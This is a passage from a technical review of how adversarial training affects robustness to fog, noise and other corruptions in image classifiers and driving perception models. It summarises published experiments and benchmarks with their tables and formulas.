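The first term is the average loss on the n training examples. The second term takes the worst loss in each of k domains D_i, each with a required answer z_i, and averages these losses. λ sets the weight of the second term. The algorithm trains for a minimum period and then continues until the worst loss in every domain is at most a chosen threshold δ.

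Lechner and colleagues call a set of inputs a conditional error if the model's expected loss is above some limit on that set and below the limit everywhere else. Their Theorem 1 is meant to show that safety-domain training tends to cause such errors. If D is the union of all the domains, then

$$\mathbb E\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\mid x\in D\big] \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[L(y,f_\theta(x))\mid x\notin D\big]$$

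The proof of the inequality shows that the loss is at most δ inside the domains and the expected loss is at least δ outside them. The algorithm would have kept training if the loss inside were higher than δ. The expected loss outside is at least as high as the average training loss, which is itself at least δ.

The first step is sound if the developer calculates a true upper bound on the worst loss. It is only approximate with PGD, which can miss the worst point. The step also depends on an assumption by Lechner and colleagues that the required answer in each domain matches the correct label of any real input there.

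The second step has a gap because it needs the average training loss to be at least δ, while the stated assumption is only that the total of both terms is at least δ. Suppose δ is 0.10, λ is 1, the average training loss is 0.06 and the worst loss in every domain is 0.08. The total is 0.14, which satisfies the assumption, but the training loss is below δ, so the proof fails. If the assumption applied to the first term alone, the step would hold, but it would be a strong condition. The developer would have to require a lower loss everywhere in the protected sets than the model's average loss on its training data, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

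Ordinary adversarial training rarely meets this condition. Each training image lies inside its own domain, so its loss cannot exceed the worst loss in that domain, which is at most δ. The average training loss is therefore also at most δ, but the proof requires it to be at least δ. Both can be true only if the loss on every training image is exactly δ. Lechner and colleagues present adversarial training as a special case of their method, but the theorem almost never applies to it.

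Even where the theorem holds, it compares two groups of inputs for one network, not adversarial training with standard training. Suppose a standard network has an expected loss of 0.50 inside the domains and 0.30 outside, and safety-domain training lowers these to 0.05 and 0.20. The inequality holds for the new network, even though its expected loss is lower than the standard network's both inside and outside the domains. The theorem also concerns only inputs from the same distribution as the training data, so it does not apply to fog if that data contains none.

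Lechner and colleagues compare safety-domain training with standard training in a further argument and in trials with a real robot. They argue that the inputs a network handles worse after safety-domain training than after standard training tend to lie near the edges of the domains. To reach this conclusion, they assume that retraining a network does not introduce new errors, and that a network's loss on one example does not depend on its loss on examples more than a distance K away.

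The second assumption is doubtful for neural networks, which use the same weights for every image. Half-density fog moves an image far beyond any usual perturbation budget. If K is smaller than that distance, adversarial training on clear images should not change performance in thick fog, but the CIFAR-10 network lost 32 points in thick fog. If K is large enough to include thick fog, "near the edge" covers almost any image a car's camera could record, and we can no longer use the argument to predict where the errors will be.

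## Controlled experiments on ordinary photographs

Researchers have measured the relation between adversarial and corruption robustness most closely in image classification, where a network gives one label to a whole photograph. Classifiers take little compute to train, so an experimenter can train a dozen that differ only in their perturbation budget, test them on the same corrupted images and see which corruptions became easier and which harder.

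Some of these results should carry over to driving, because object detectors commonly start from a network trained to classify photographs, and driving benchmarks apply many of the same simulated corruptions. But classification photographs mostly show one large object, and those in CIFAR-10 are only 32 pixels wide, while a street image contains many small objects that the detector also has to locate. The results are therefore better evidence of which corruptions adversarial training helps or hurts a model on than of how much a driving model would gain or lose.

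### Broad patterns and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, used spatial frequency to explain why adversarial training helps with noise but harms performance in fog. A Fourier transform expresses an image as a sum of striped wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns have broad stripes, and their brightness may rise and fall only once across the image. At the highest frequency, neighbouring pixels alternate between light and dark. An evening sky is almost all low frequency, while rough tarmac and the sharp edge of a lane marking contain a lot of high frequency.

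Most of the energy in a natural photograph is at low frequencies, but a network can recognise objects from low or high frequencies alone. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on filtered photographs. Accuracy was above 30% when the images kept only low frequencies and looked like simple blobs of colour, and above 50% when they kept only high frequencies and were nearly invisible to people.

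They then measured the frequencies of each corruption by subtracting the clean image from the corrupted one and transforming the difference. Gaussian noise was spread evenly over all frequencies, so it has far more high-frequency content than a photograph. Many blurs remove or change fine detail, so the differences they produce are also relatively high in frequency. Fog and reduced contrast mostly change the low frequencies.

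To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one wave pattern at a time to test images:

$$\tilde X_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

The experiment maps a network's weak frequencies by adding a wave pattern of a chosen size and random sign to each image, then measuring the error rate for each frequency and direction. The standard CIFAR-10 network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise each made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest. When the added noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the standard network made fewer than half as many errors as either the adversarially trained network or the one trained on Gaussian noise.

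On this account, training against small perturbations makes a network ignore fine detail and rely more on broad patterns. This helps under noise or blur, which spoil the detail, but hurts under fog, which spoils the broad patterns. If this is right, removing the fine detail from the images should have a similar effect. To test this, Yin and colleagues also trained a network behind a low-pass filter, which lets only low frequencies through. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severity levels.

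| Condition | Standard | Adversarially trained | Low-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | 92.4 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 74.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 89.3 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 85.3 | 91.6 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 90.0 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 69.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 81.9 |
| All 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 81.0 | 83.0 |

The low-pass filter involves no attack, yet it produces the same pattern of gains and losses. The opposite filter gives further support on ImageNet, where a network that received only high frequencies scored 65% in fog, compared with 57% for the standard network and 40% for the low-pass one.

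Adversarial training lowered accuracy in fog by 17 or 18 points both in this study and in the one by Ford and colleagues, but the losses on contrast differed. The adversarially trained networks scored 77.0% on contrast in both studies, while the standard network scored 92.2% in theirs and 82.3% in this one. The loss on contrast was therefore about 15 points in their study and only 5 in this one.

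Whether adversarial training appears to help can depend on the summary score. It raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 77.3% to 81.0%, but the mean corruption error, with the standard network as the baseline, got worse, from 100 to 108. Mean corruption error averages the ratios of the adversarially trained network's error rates to the standard network's, so it gives more weight to corruptions that the standard network handled well. In shot noise, the error rate fell from 32.3% to 17.3%, a ratio of 0.53, while in fog it rose from 10.0% to 27.4%, a ratio of 2.7. The higher error rates in fog and brightness therefore outweigh a large improvement in noise.

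Frequency only partly explains how fog affects a network's accuracy. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise that matched fog's average strength at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as intended, but its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can easily learn to ignore high frequencies, because photographs have little energy there, but can't ignore low frequencies without losing much of the picture. Another possible reason is that fog reduces the contrast between objects, while added noise does not. They also trained networks on every corruption they could apply except the one being tested. This raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 94.5%, but accuracy in fog only from 90.0% to 90.6%.

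AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations that its developers tuned for clean accuracy, did better. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes because they overlap with the benchmark, and the network still scored 94.6% in fog and 86.1% on average. A network can therefore gain robustness to both noise and fog, though this one was still worse than the standard network at some frequencies.

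A pedestrian 20 pixels wide in a 1600-pixel-wide image consists mostly of fine detail. If adversarial training makes a detector disregard fine detail, as this account suggests, the detector may miss distant pedestrians even in clear weather. Experiments on these photographs can't test that possibility.

### Smaller budgets

The adversarially trained networks above used perturbation budgets chosen for resisting attacks. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, noted that earlier studies had mostly tested published defended models without adjusting the budget, and asked which budget would work best for corruptions. A ResNet-18 with standard training on CIFAR-10 classified about 74.5% of corrupted images correctly. Adversarial training with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lowered this to 73.8%, but a budget of 1/255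 raised it to 82.7%.

Their explanation is the trade-off with clean accuracy. Beyond some budget, the lost accuracy on clean images also lowers the score on corrupted ones, so the network that best resists attacks is not the one that best handles corruptions. This matters for a carmaker that wants one model to satisfy both its security and its safety engineers, because a budget of 1/255 covers much weaker attacks than the usual test at 8/255.

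The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet. Kireev and colleagues searched for the best settings for each method.

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 corrupted | ImageNet-100 clean | ImageNet-100 corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.1 | 74.6 | 86.6 | 47.5 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 47.7 |
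| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 | 48.4 |
| Adversarial, perceptual (RLAT) | 93.1 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 48.8 |
| Gaussian noise on all images | 92.5 | 80.5 | 86.4 | 46.7 |
| Gaussian noise on half | 93.2 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 55.2 |
| AugMix with consistency term | 95.0 | 88.6 | 88.4 | 59.3 |
| AugMix with consistency term, plus RLAT | 94.8 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 61.1 |

ℓ2 adversarial training gained almost 9 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 1 on ImageNet-100. Street images are larger still, so the second figure is probably the better guide. The search for settings used the benchmark's own corruptions, which could flatter a method, but Kireev and colleagues report that a search on separate validation corruptions led to the same results.

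The two rows for Gaussian noise show a problem that Kireev and colleagues call σ-overfitting. A network that trains on noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 in every image has its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level, and its loss rises when the noise is stronger or weaker. This happens because the noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, nearly always has a length close to 0.05 × √3,072, or about 2.8. The network therefore trains on a thin shell of images at that distance from each photograph, and nothing in its training controls the loss at smaller distances.

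Leaving half of the images in each batch clean removes most of the problem. Adversarial training avoids it because the attacker may choose any point inside the budget, not only points at its edge. The training helped even though the best ℓ2 budget was only 0.1 and common corruptions change a CIFAR-10 image by at least ten times as much. Kireev and colleagues compare this to the link between noise and the distance to the nearest error, but they have no proof that a similar link holds for corruptions as varied as these.

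The perceptual variant starts from the idea that pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images look. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel changes many values and is hard to notice. The LPIPS distance (learned perceptual image patch similarity) instead compares the activations, or internal signals, that two images produce in a neural network:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2 = \sum_{l} \alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

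Here φ_l(x) is the set of activations at layer l, and the weights α_l come from people's judgements of which images look alike. An attack within a limit on this distance is expensive to compute, because the attacker has to find an image whose activations all stay within the limit. Relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT) drops that requirement and perturbs the activations directly. For a single layer, with h as the rest of the network, the attacker solves

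$$\max_{\|\tilde\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L\big(h(\phi(x)+\tilde\delta),\,y\big)$$

RLAT needs only one gradient step because the activations φ(x) + δ̃ don't have to correspond to a real image. Training with it on CIFAR-10 took 1.8 hours, compared with 9.4 for an earlier perceptual method and 0.8 for standard training. RLAT beat ordinary adversarial training by less than a point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of simple image transformations and can add a term that rewards consistent predictions, did much better than any adversarial method alone. Adding RLAT to AugMix gained another 1.0 point on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on ImageNet-100.

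With small perturbation budgets, ℓ2 adversarial training improved average accuracy in each of the four corruption groups, including weather. Accuracy in fog and on contrast still fell under every method compared, including Gaussian noise and a penalty on large gradients. Gains on the other weather corruptions must have outweighed the loss in fog.

Adversarial training can also change how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average gap between the two was 16.6 points for the standard network and 10.8 for the ℓ∞-trained one. A smaller gap could help a planner that weighs uncertain detections. But on ImageNet-100, the gap grew from 10.0 to 12.4 points with ℓ∞ training and shrank only slightly with ℓ2.

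### Separate statistics for attacked images

AdvProp uses attacks to improve recognition in general, not to defend against attackers. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) reports the usual loss of clean accuracy when an EfficientNet-B3 network is trained only on attacked ImageNet images. The network scored 78.2% on clean images, against 81.7% with standard training. Training on attacked images first and clean images afterwards recovered almost all of the difference. With the larger EfficientNet-B7, this two-stage training scored 0.3 points higher than standard training.

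They suspected that the damage came from mixing clean and attacked images in the network's batch normalisation layers. Such a layer subtracts a feature's mean over the current batch of images and divides by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature averages 0.2 on clean images and 0.8 on attacked ones. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the layer subtracts 0.5, so neither group is centred on zero.

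AdvProp gives each kind of image its own normalisation statistics and shares the rest of the network. For every batch of clean images, the developer attacks the network using the auxiliary statistics, runs the clean images through the main statistics and the attacked images through the auxiliary ones, and minimises the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[L(\theta,x,y)+\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

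After training, the developer discards the auxiliary layers. The maximum perturbation ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, and the best value depended on the network.

On ImageNet-C, the mean corruption error fell by 2.1 to 6.1 points for all six networks from EfficientNet-B0 to B5. The method also helped on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard to classify, some because of fog or partly hidden objects. The smallest network gained 0.4 points on it and B5 gained 5.0. ImageNet-A mixes so many difficulties that these gains can't be attributed to better handling of fog.

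The separate statistics may matter less than the small perturbation budgets. When Kireev and colleagues compared the methods on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, AdvProp scored 82.9% and ordinary ℓ∞ adversarial training with a well-chosen budget scored 82.7%. AdvProp kept more accuracy on clean images (94.7% against 93.3%). It also takes a lot of computation, since each training batch needs its own multi-step attack. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that shortening the training to reduce computation severely degraded the results, and proposes a version that needs less computation.

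### Attacks on shifted photographs

All of these experiments concern failure (a), in which adversarial training brings no benefit without an attacker. The largest test of failure (b), in which the protection itself weakens on shifted data, is *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). *RobustBench* tests defended models against attacks on images like their training data, and *OODRobustBench* complements it by adding attacks on shifted images. Li and colleagues tested 706 defended models in about 60,700 separate evaluations.

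The benchmark uses 23 shifts in the data. Fifteen are the familiar simulated corruptions, and the other eight are alternative test sets for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with photographs from new sources, unusual viewpoints or artistic renderings. The attacks were of the same type and budget as those used to train each model, so any fall in robust accuracy comes from the change in images. The benchmark tests unfamiliar attacks separately. On average, robust accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training, 20 points for those with ℓ2 training and 27 points for ImageNet models.

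The CIFAR-10 models with ℓ∞ training lost an average of 30 points in fog and 32 under contrast changes, but only 9 under Gaussian noise. The low-frequency corruptions did the most damage, which fits the frequency account. These losses don't by themselves prove that the protection weakened, since plain accuracy also falls on shifted images.

The table separates the two effects by comparing robust accuracy with plain accuracy for three models: BDM, which has the highest robust accuracy on unshifted images; TRADES, a well-known older method; and FBF, a fast training method with weaker protection. "Shifted" is the average over the data shifts, weighting the corruptions and the alternative test sets equally. The last column divides robust accuracy by plain accuracy, which gives the share of correctly classified images that are still classified correctly under attack.

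| Model | Images | Accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Share that resists attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | Original | 93.2 | 70.7 | 76 |
| BDM | Shifted | 76.0 | 44.4 | 58 |
| TRADES | Original | 84.9 | 52.6 | 62 |
| TRADES | Shifted | 66.5 | 31.6 | 48 |
| FBF | Original | 83.3 | 43.3 | 52 |
| FBF | Shifted | 64.9 | 25.3 | 39 |

Failure (b) does occur, at least on photographs. The last column falls by 13 to 18 points, so the protection weakens even on images that the model still classifies correctly. The column would have stayed roughly the same if the shift had only made images harder to recognise.

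Li and colleagues also report that the most robust models lose the most robustness, and describe the returns as diminishing. This is true in percentage points, as BDM loses 26 and FBF loses 18. But BDM keeps a larger share of its original robust accuracy (63%, against 58% for FBF) and still leads by 19 points after the shift, down from 27.

Robust accuracy on unshifted images predicts robust accuracy on shifted ones well, and the relationship is usually linear. For example, a line through BDM and FBF predicts 31.8% for TRADES, which scores 31.6%. A developer can therefore compare defended models on ordinary test images and usually find the one that holds up best on shifted ones. But the exceptions can be severe. One model, HAT, lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average of 9, and it fell from 22nd place to 57th under the benchmark's combined score for shifted data and unfamiliar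 attacks.

Li and colleagues extend the same line to predict that existing methods will reach at most 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet data. To get past this limit, they tried extra training data, data augmentation, larger models and newer architectures, but most brought little or no benefit. A few adversarial training methods looked more promising.

### From classifiers to detectors

Robustness that a network learns on photographs can help a driving model only if it remains after further training. A developer usually starts with a backbone, which is a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, then adds layers for detecting objects and trains the whole system on the new task. Yamada and Otani (2022) tested how much of the backbone's robustness remains after this training in *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*

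They used COCO, a set of everyday photographs, for detection and ADE20K for segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel. Two of their ResNet-50 backbones, ANT and DeepAug+, had been trained on deliberately altered images. Swin-T, a transformer network of similar size, had no robustness training. They also tested four published ResNet-50 backbones with ℓ2 adversarial training. The table shows how much performance fell, in per cent, under the fifteen corruptions after they trained the whole system.

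| Backbone | ImageNet | COCO detection | ADE20K segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.3 | 26.5 | 24.4 |
| ANT | 15.8 | 23.6 | 23.6 |
| DeepAug+ | 9.1 | 21.8 | 21.4 |
| Swin-T | 15.1 | 18.1 | 15.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.1 | 20.7 | 24.4 | 22.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 22.0 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 3 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Adversarial, ε = 5 | 23.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |

DeepAug+ nearly halved the fall in accuracy on ImageNet but kept only a small part of that advantage in detection, where Swin-T did best. When Yamada and Otani froze the backbone and trained only the new layers, the detectors kept more of the robustness. Detection performance in simulated weather then fell by 17.6% with the ordinary backbone, 11.3% with DeepAug+ and 10.1% with Swin-T. But developers rarely freeze the backbone, because doing so usually worsens performance on clean images.

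The order of the four adversarially trained backbones reverses between ImageNet and the two new tasks. The backbone trained with the smallest perturbation budget does best on ImageNet and worst in detection and segmentation. Yamada and Otani conclude that adversarially training the backbone does not help robustness transfer to new tasks. This slightly overstates their results, since all four backbones lost a smaller share of their performance than the ordinary ResNet-50 on both tasks.

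The smaller share may not mean better detection, because clean performance dropped as the adversarial budget grew. Architecture made a larger difference than any of the budgets, though the comparison covers only ResNet and Swin networks.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these networks are small by current standards, and the trade-off between clean accuracy and adversarial robustness has since narrowed. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the frequency experiments had 87.3% clean accuracy, 9 points below its standard counterpart. A model in *OODRobustBench* that combines two networks reaches 95.2% clean accuracy and classifies 69.5% of images correctly under attack at 8/255. But its robust accuracy falls to 43.3% on shifted data, so higher clean accuracy has not removed failure (b).

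Performance on simulated corruptions has also improved, mainly without adversarial training. *LAION-C* (2025) found that the models it tested averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, and argues that the older benchmark may no longer be hard enough. The same models scored much lower on LAION-C's own distortions, and their scores varied more.

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models that had learned from between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Their title uses "adversarial" broadly. The tests include the ImageNet-C corruptions, geometric masks and changes of artistic style, but no small perturbations computed from a model's gradients. They measured how often a change made a model misclassify an image that it had got right, and fitted this rate to the number of training images N:

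$$\text{failure rate (\%)} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} N$$

The formula gives a failure rate of 36% for 1.2 million images and 23% for 22 billion, a modest drop for about 18,000 times as much data. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points. Larger models also tend to be trained on more data, and these two fits do not separate the effects of size and data. Data quality mattered too. The best model, DINOv2-G, was trained on a curated collection and failed 10.3% of the time, while models trained on roughly 155 times as much data came close but did not match it.

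Even large models can be sensitive to ordinary image changes. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large pretrained models from OpenAI and Meta on nine everyday changes, such as JPEG compression and adjustments to brightness or contrast. They found that the models were generally not robust and that the changes also lowered accuracy on tasks that relied on the models' output. Further training can help, but sometimes only with the type of corruption used in training. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses "adversarial" to describe training on corrupted images, found that transformers trained on either blur or noise improved on that corruption but hardly changed on the other.

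For adversarial training in the strict sense, the largest recent comparison is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). It took 40 pretrained backbones, trained them further against ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255 on six datasets, and measured accuracy on clean images, under three types of attack and under common corruptions. One of its two training methods was the standard min-max formula, and the other was TRADES:

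$$L(\theta,x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x')\big)$$

Here x′ is the attacked image, KL measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between x and x′, and β weights that difference. The first term rewards accuracy on clean images, and the second rewards giving the same answer under attack. TRADES did better overall, especially in large models. Convolutional networks trained on large labelled datasets often beat transformers, whereas Swin-T had the advantage in Yamada and Otani's detectors. Backbones that were already adversarially trained were the best choice when computation was limited, but their advantage shrank in larger models.

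The comparison was designed to help developers choose between adversarially trained models. All 1,440 of its training runs used one of the two adversarial methods, so it can't show whether the same backbones would have been more robust to corruptions after standard training. Its eleven corruption types include snow and contrast but not fog, the corruption with the largest loss in the older experiments.

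## Experiments on driving perception

The large benchmarks of driving perception mostly rank released networks rather than comparing one network with and without a defence. Such rankings can show whether the networks that do best under attack also do best in snow, but they can't show whether a defence helps, because the networks also differ in architecture, size and training data.

### The cost of degraded images

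The detector that Michaelis and colleagues tested on corrupted street scenes fell to a third of its clean performance. Newer detectors have higher clean scores, but whether the improvement carries over to corrupted images depends on which part of the detector improved. The table gives some of the group's 2019 results in average precision on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Corrupted | Share kept (%) |
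|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 50.6 | 32.7 | 64.7 |

Faster R-CNN with the larger backbone scores almost the same as Cascade Mask R-CNN on clean images but 2.7 points higher on corrupted ones. Changing only the backbone of Faster R-CNN left the loss from corruption at about 18 points, so the whole gain on clean images carried over to corrupted ones. Detectors with better detection layers still kept only about half of their clean score under corruption. Michaelis and colleagues infer that better detection layers can't recover information that the backbone has already lost. On Cityscapes, Mask R-CNN scored 1.1 points higher than Faster R-CNN on clean images but 0.5 points lower on corrupted ones.

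RoboBEV covers 33 bird's-eye-view models. Thirty use only cameras, and three also use LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. Xie and colleagues made 24 corrupted versions of the nuScenes validation images, 866,736 images in all. Models with higher clean scores usually scored higher under corruption, but they didn't necessarily keep a larger share of their clean score.

Some design choices were associated with greater robustness. Many bird's-eye-view models estimate a depth for every pixel and use it to place image features on the map. Others start from candidate objects in three-dimensional space and look up the matching image features. Xie and colleagues found that models that don't estimate depth showed promise for robustness, possibly because a wrong depth can put a correctly recognised car in the wrong place. Pretraining and using many earlier frames also helped.

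More recent detectors still lose much of their accuracy under corruption. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tested 61 detectors on COCO under 15 ordinary corruptions and 10 that account for scene depth. On most corruptions, scores were reasonable but well below those on clean images. The detectors failed almost completely on a few of the depth-based corruptions, including fog and two kinds of motion blur.

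These benchmarks mostly corrupt single images or short sequences from existing datasets. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) provides new video from a forward-facing camera in a car in Michigan, with ten clean clips of 128 frames each. Aher applied twelve corruptions at five severity levels to every clip, producing 600 corrupted clips. The corruptions include glare, wrong exposure and drops or dirt on the lens, and each corrupted frame lines up exactly with its clean original. A tester can therefore follow a car detected in the clean clip and see at which severity, and for how many frames, the detector misses it in the corrupted versions.

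The 600 clips come from only 43 seconds of driving, all in sunny or cloudy weather. Aher provides no boxes or pixel labels, so a tester can measure how much corruption changes a model's output but not how often the clean output was right. DRIVE-C gives each clip a sensor-health score between 0 and 1. Aher computed the score from the severity and a weight for each corruption, so it always falls as severity rises and doesn't measure how many objects a detector would miss.

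Aher also trained a baseline network to estimate this score from the video. A car could use the estimate to recognise that its camera has become unreliable. Over all clips, the correlation between estimate and score was only 0.34. It was high for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73) but low for snow (0.29), defocus (0.12) and sensor noise (−0.16).

### Damage and attacks on part of the image

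Glare or dirt on a lens often spoils only part of an image. *Benchmarking the Spatial Robustness of DNNs via Natural and Adversarial Localized Corruptions* (Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 segmentation networks under such damage on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Twelve rely mainly on convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. The other two are versions of SegFormer, a transformer whose attention layers let every part of an image influence every other part.

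Their metrics separate the damaged area from the rest. Let M mark the S damaged pixels in an image of H × W pixels, with Mᵢ = 1 for a damaged pixel i and 0 for an intact one. For a damaged image x_M with correct labels yᵢ, the accuracies inside and outside the damage are

$$A_M=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i:\,M_i=1}\mathbb 1\big[f_i(x_M)=y_i\big],\qquad A_{\overline M}=\frac{1}{HW-S}\sum_{i:\,M_i=0}\mathbb 1\big[f_i(x_M)=y_i\big]$$

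The bracket is 1 if the network labels pixel i correctly and 0 otherwise. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues average both figures over the images. A_M stays high if the network uses the intact surroundings to infer what the damage hides, while accuracy outside the damage falls if the damage causes errors elsewhere in the image. The team also reports a relative corruption error, the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy without damage.

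For the natural corruption tests, each image was cut into squares of 256 by 256 pixels, and each square had a 50% chance of being corrupted. The table gives the percentage accuracy of six of the networks at the highest severity.

| Network | Clean | Snow, inside | Snow, outside | Noise, inside | Noise, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer-B1 | 80.9 | 21.1 | 74.5 | 42.2 | 77.7 |
| SegFormer-B0 | 79.3 | 19.6 | 69.9 | 34.8 | 73.0 |
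| BiSeNet (ResNet-101) | 82.3 | 19.8 | 68.2 | 22.4 | 70.7 |
| DeepLabV3 (ResNet) | 80.6 | 22.3 | 66.1 | 16.3 | 58.1 |
| DeepLabV3 (MobileNet) | 76.7 | 25.2 | 59.9 | 20.2 | 57.6 |
| PSPNet | 81.6 | 11.6 | 60.4 | 15.6 | 59.8 |

The SegFormers do best outside the corrupted area. Under noise, SegFormer-B1 loses about 3 points in the intact half of the image, while DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone loses more than 22. The SegFormers also lead clearly in the noisy area, but three convolutional networks beat both of them in snow-covered areas. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues describe transformers as notably robust to local natural corruptions, but that description is too broad for the snow-covered areas.

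The adversarial test places a small square of perturbed pixels in the centre of the image. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues score only the pixels outside it, since any of these networks would get nearly everything inside the square wrong. They found that a single attack understates the danger. Most pixels in a street scene belong to the road, so an attack on all pixels at once mainly disrupts the road and may leave the cars alone. Their procedure therefore runs several attacks in the same square:

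1. The attacker computes a perturbation against all the pixels that the network labels correctly.
2. The attacker removes the pixels that this perturbation fooled from the list of targets and computes a new perturbation against the rest.
3. After a set number of rounds, the tester counts a pixel as wrong if any of the perturbations fooled it.

The ranking reversed under this test. With a square of 100 by 100 pixels and three rounds, SegFormer's accuracy outside the square fell from 73% to 25% at a budget of 16/255, and to 17% at 32/255. DeepLabV3 with a ResNet backbone was much more robust. PSPNet, a convolutional network that also gathers information from across the image, lost a lot of accuracy when the square grew to 200 by 200 pixels.

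The combined score is worse than the score for any one attacked image. With the larger square and a budget of 16/255, SegFormer's relative corruption error was about 0.6 after one attack and 0.95 when five were combined. Almost every pixel is therefore vulnerable to some perturbation, but a single perturbation would not make a car get all of those pixels wrong.

Both rankings may depend on how much of the image a network uses. A network that uses the whole image can interpret a noisy area from its intact surroundings, but it also lets a small attacked area affect its predictions for distant pixels. Moving the attacked square to a corner made little difference to the SegFormers. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2019), an earlier study of convolutional networks, also found that long-range links within the network improved robustness to many natural corruptions.

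Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues also averaged the outputs of a convolutional network f₁ and a SegFormer f₂:

$$g_\gamma = \gamma f_1 + (1-\gamma) f_2$$

At a weight γ of 0.4, the pair of networks kept most of its resistance to attack and made far fewer errors in noise. A higher γ in this formula gives the convolutional network more influence, which should increase resistance to attack. The paper's text describes the opposite trend, so it is unclear which network had the weight of 0.4. The result still suggests that a developer can combine resistance to attack with resistance to noise, although this requires running two networks.

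This study shows that one driving perception network can resist attack better than another but resist natural damage worse. However, it tested only two transformers, both SegFormers, and its natural damage covered half the image while the attack covered one small square. None of the networks had an adversarial defence, so the reversal reflects differences between architectures and provides no evidence about adversarial training.

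### Attack scores against corruption scores

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* makes the comparison on a larger scale, with 76 segmentation models and the 61 detectors. Here the attacker may change the whole image. The attack score is a model's worst result across several iterative attacks, and the corruption score is its worst result across all corruptions at severity 3. For segmentation, both scores are measured in mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true areas of a class divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

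Under ℓ∞ attacks with the usual budget of 8/255, almost all the segmentation models failed completely, with scores so close to zero that they could not correlate with corruption scores. The models did somewhat better under ℓ2 attacks, where the benchmark reports a positive link between attack and corruption scores. It describes this link as strong in the summary table, positive but not strong in the main analysis, and lacking high correlation in an appendix. The link seems moderate at best.

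Even a moderate correlation may come from something the two scores have in common. The benchmark found that clean performance correlates strongly with ℓ2 attack scores and to some extent with corruption scores. Suppose the correlations are 0.8 and 0.6, and attack and corruption scores have no other link. They will still correlate with each other:

$$\rho_{\text{attack, corruption}} = \rho_{\text{clean, attack}}\times\rho_{\text{clean, corruption}} = 0.8\times0.6 = 0.48$$

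Some segmentation models would then do better under both threats simply because they are better overall. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) supports part of this explanation. On Cityscapes and ADE20K, it found clean mIoU to be a strong indicator of a segmentation model's robustness to corruptions.

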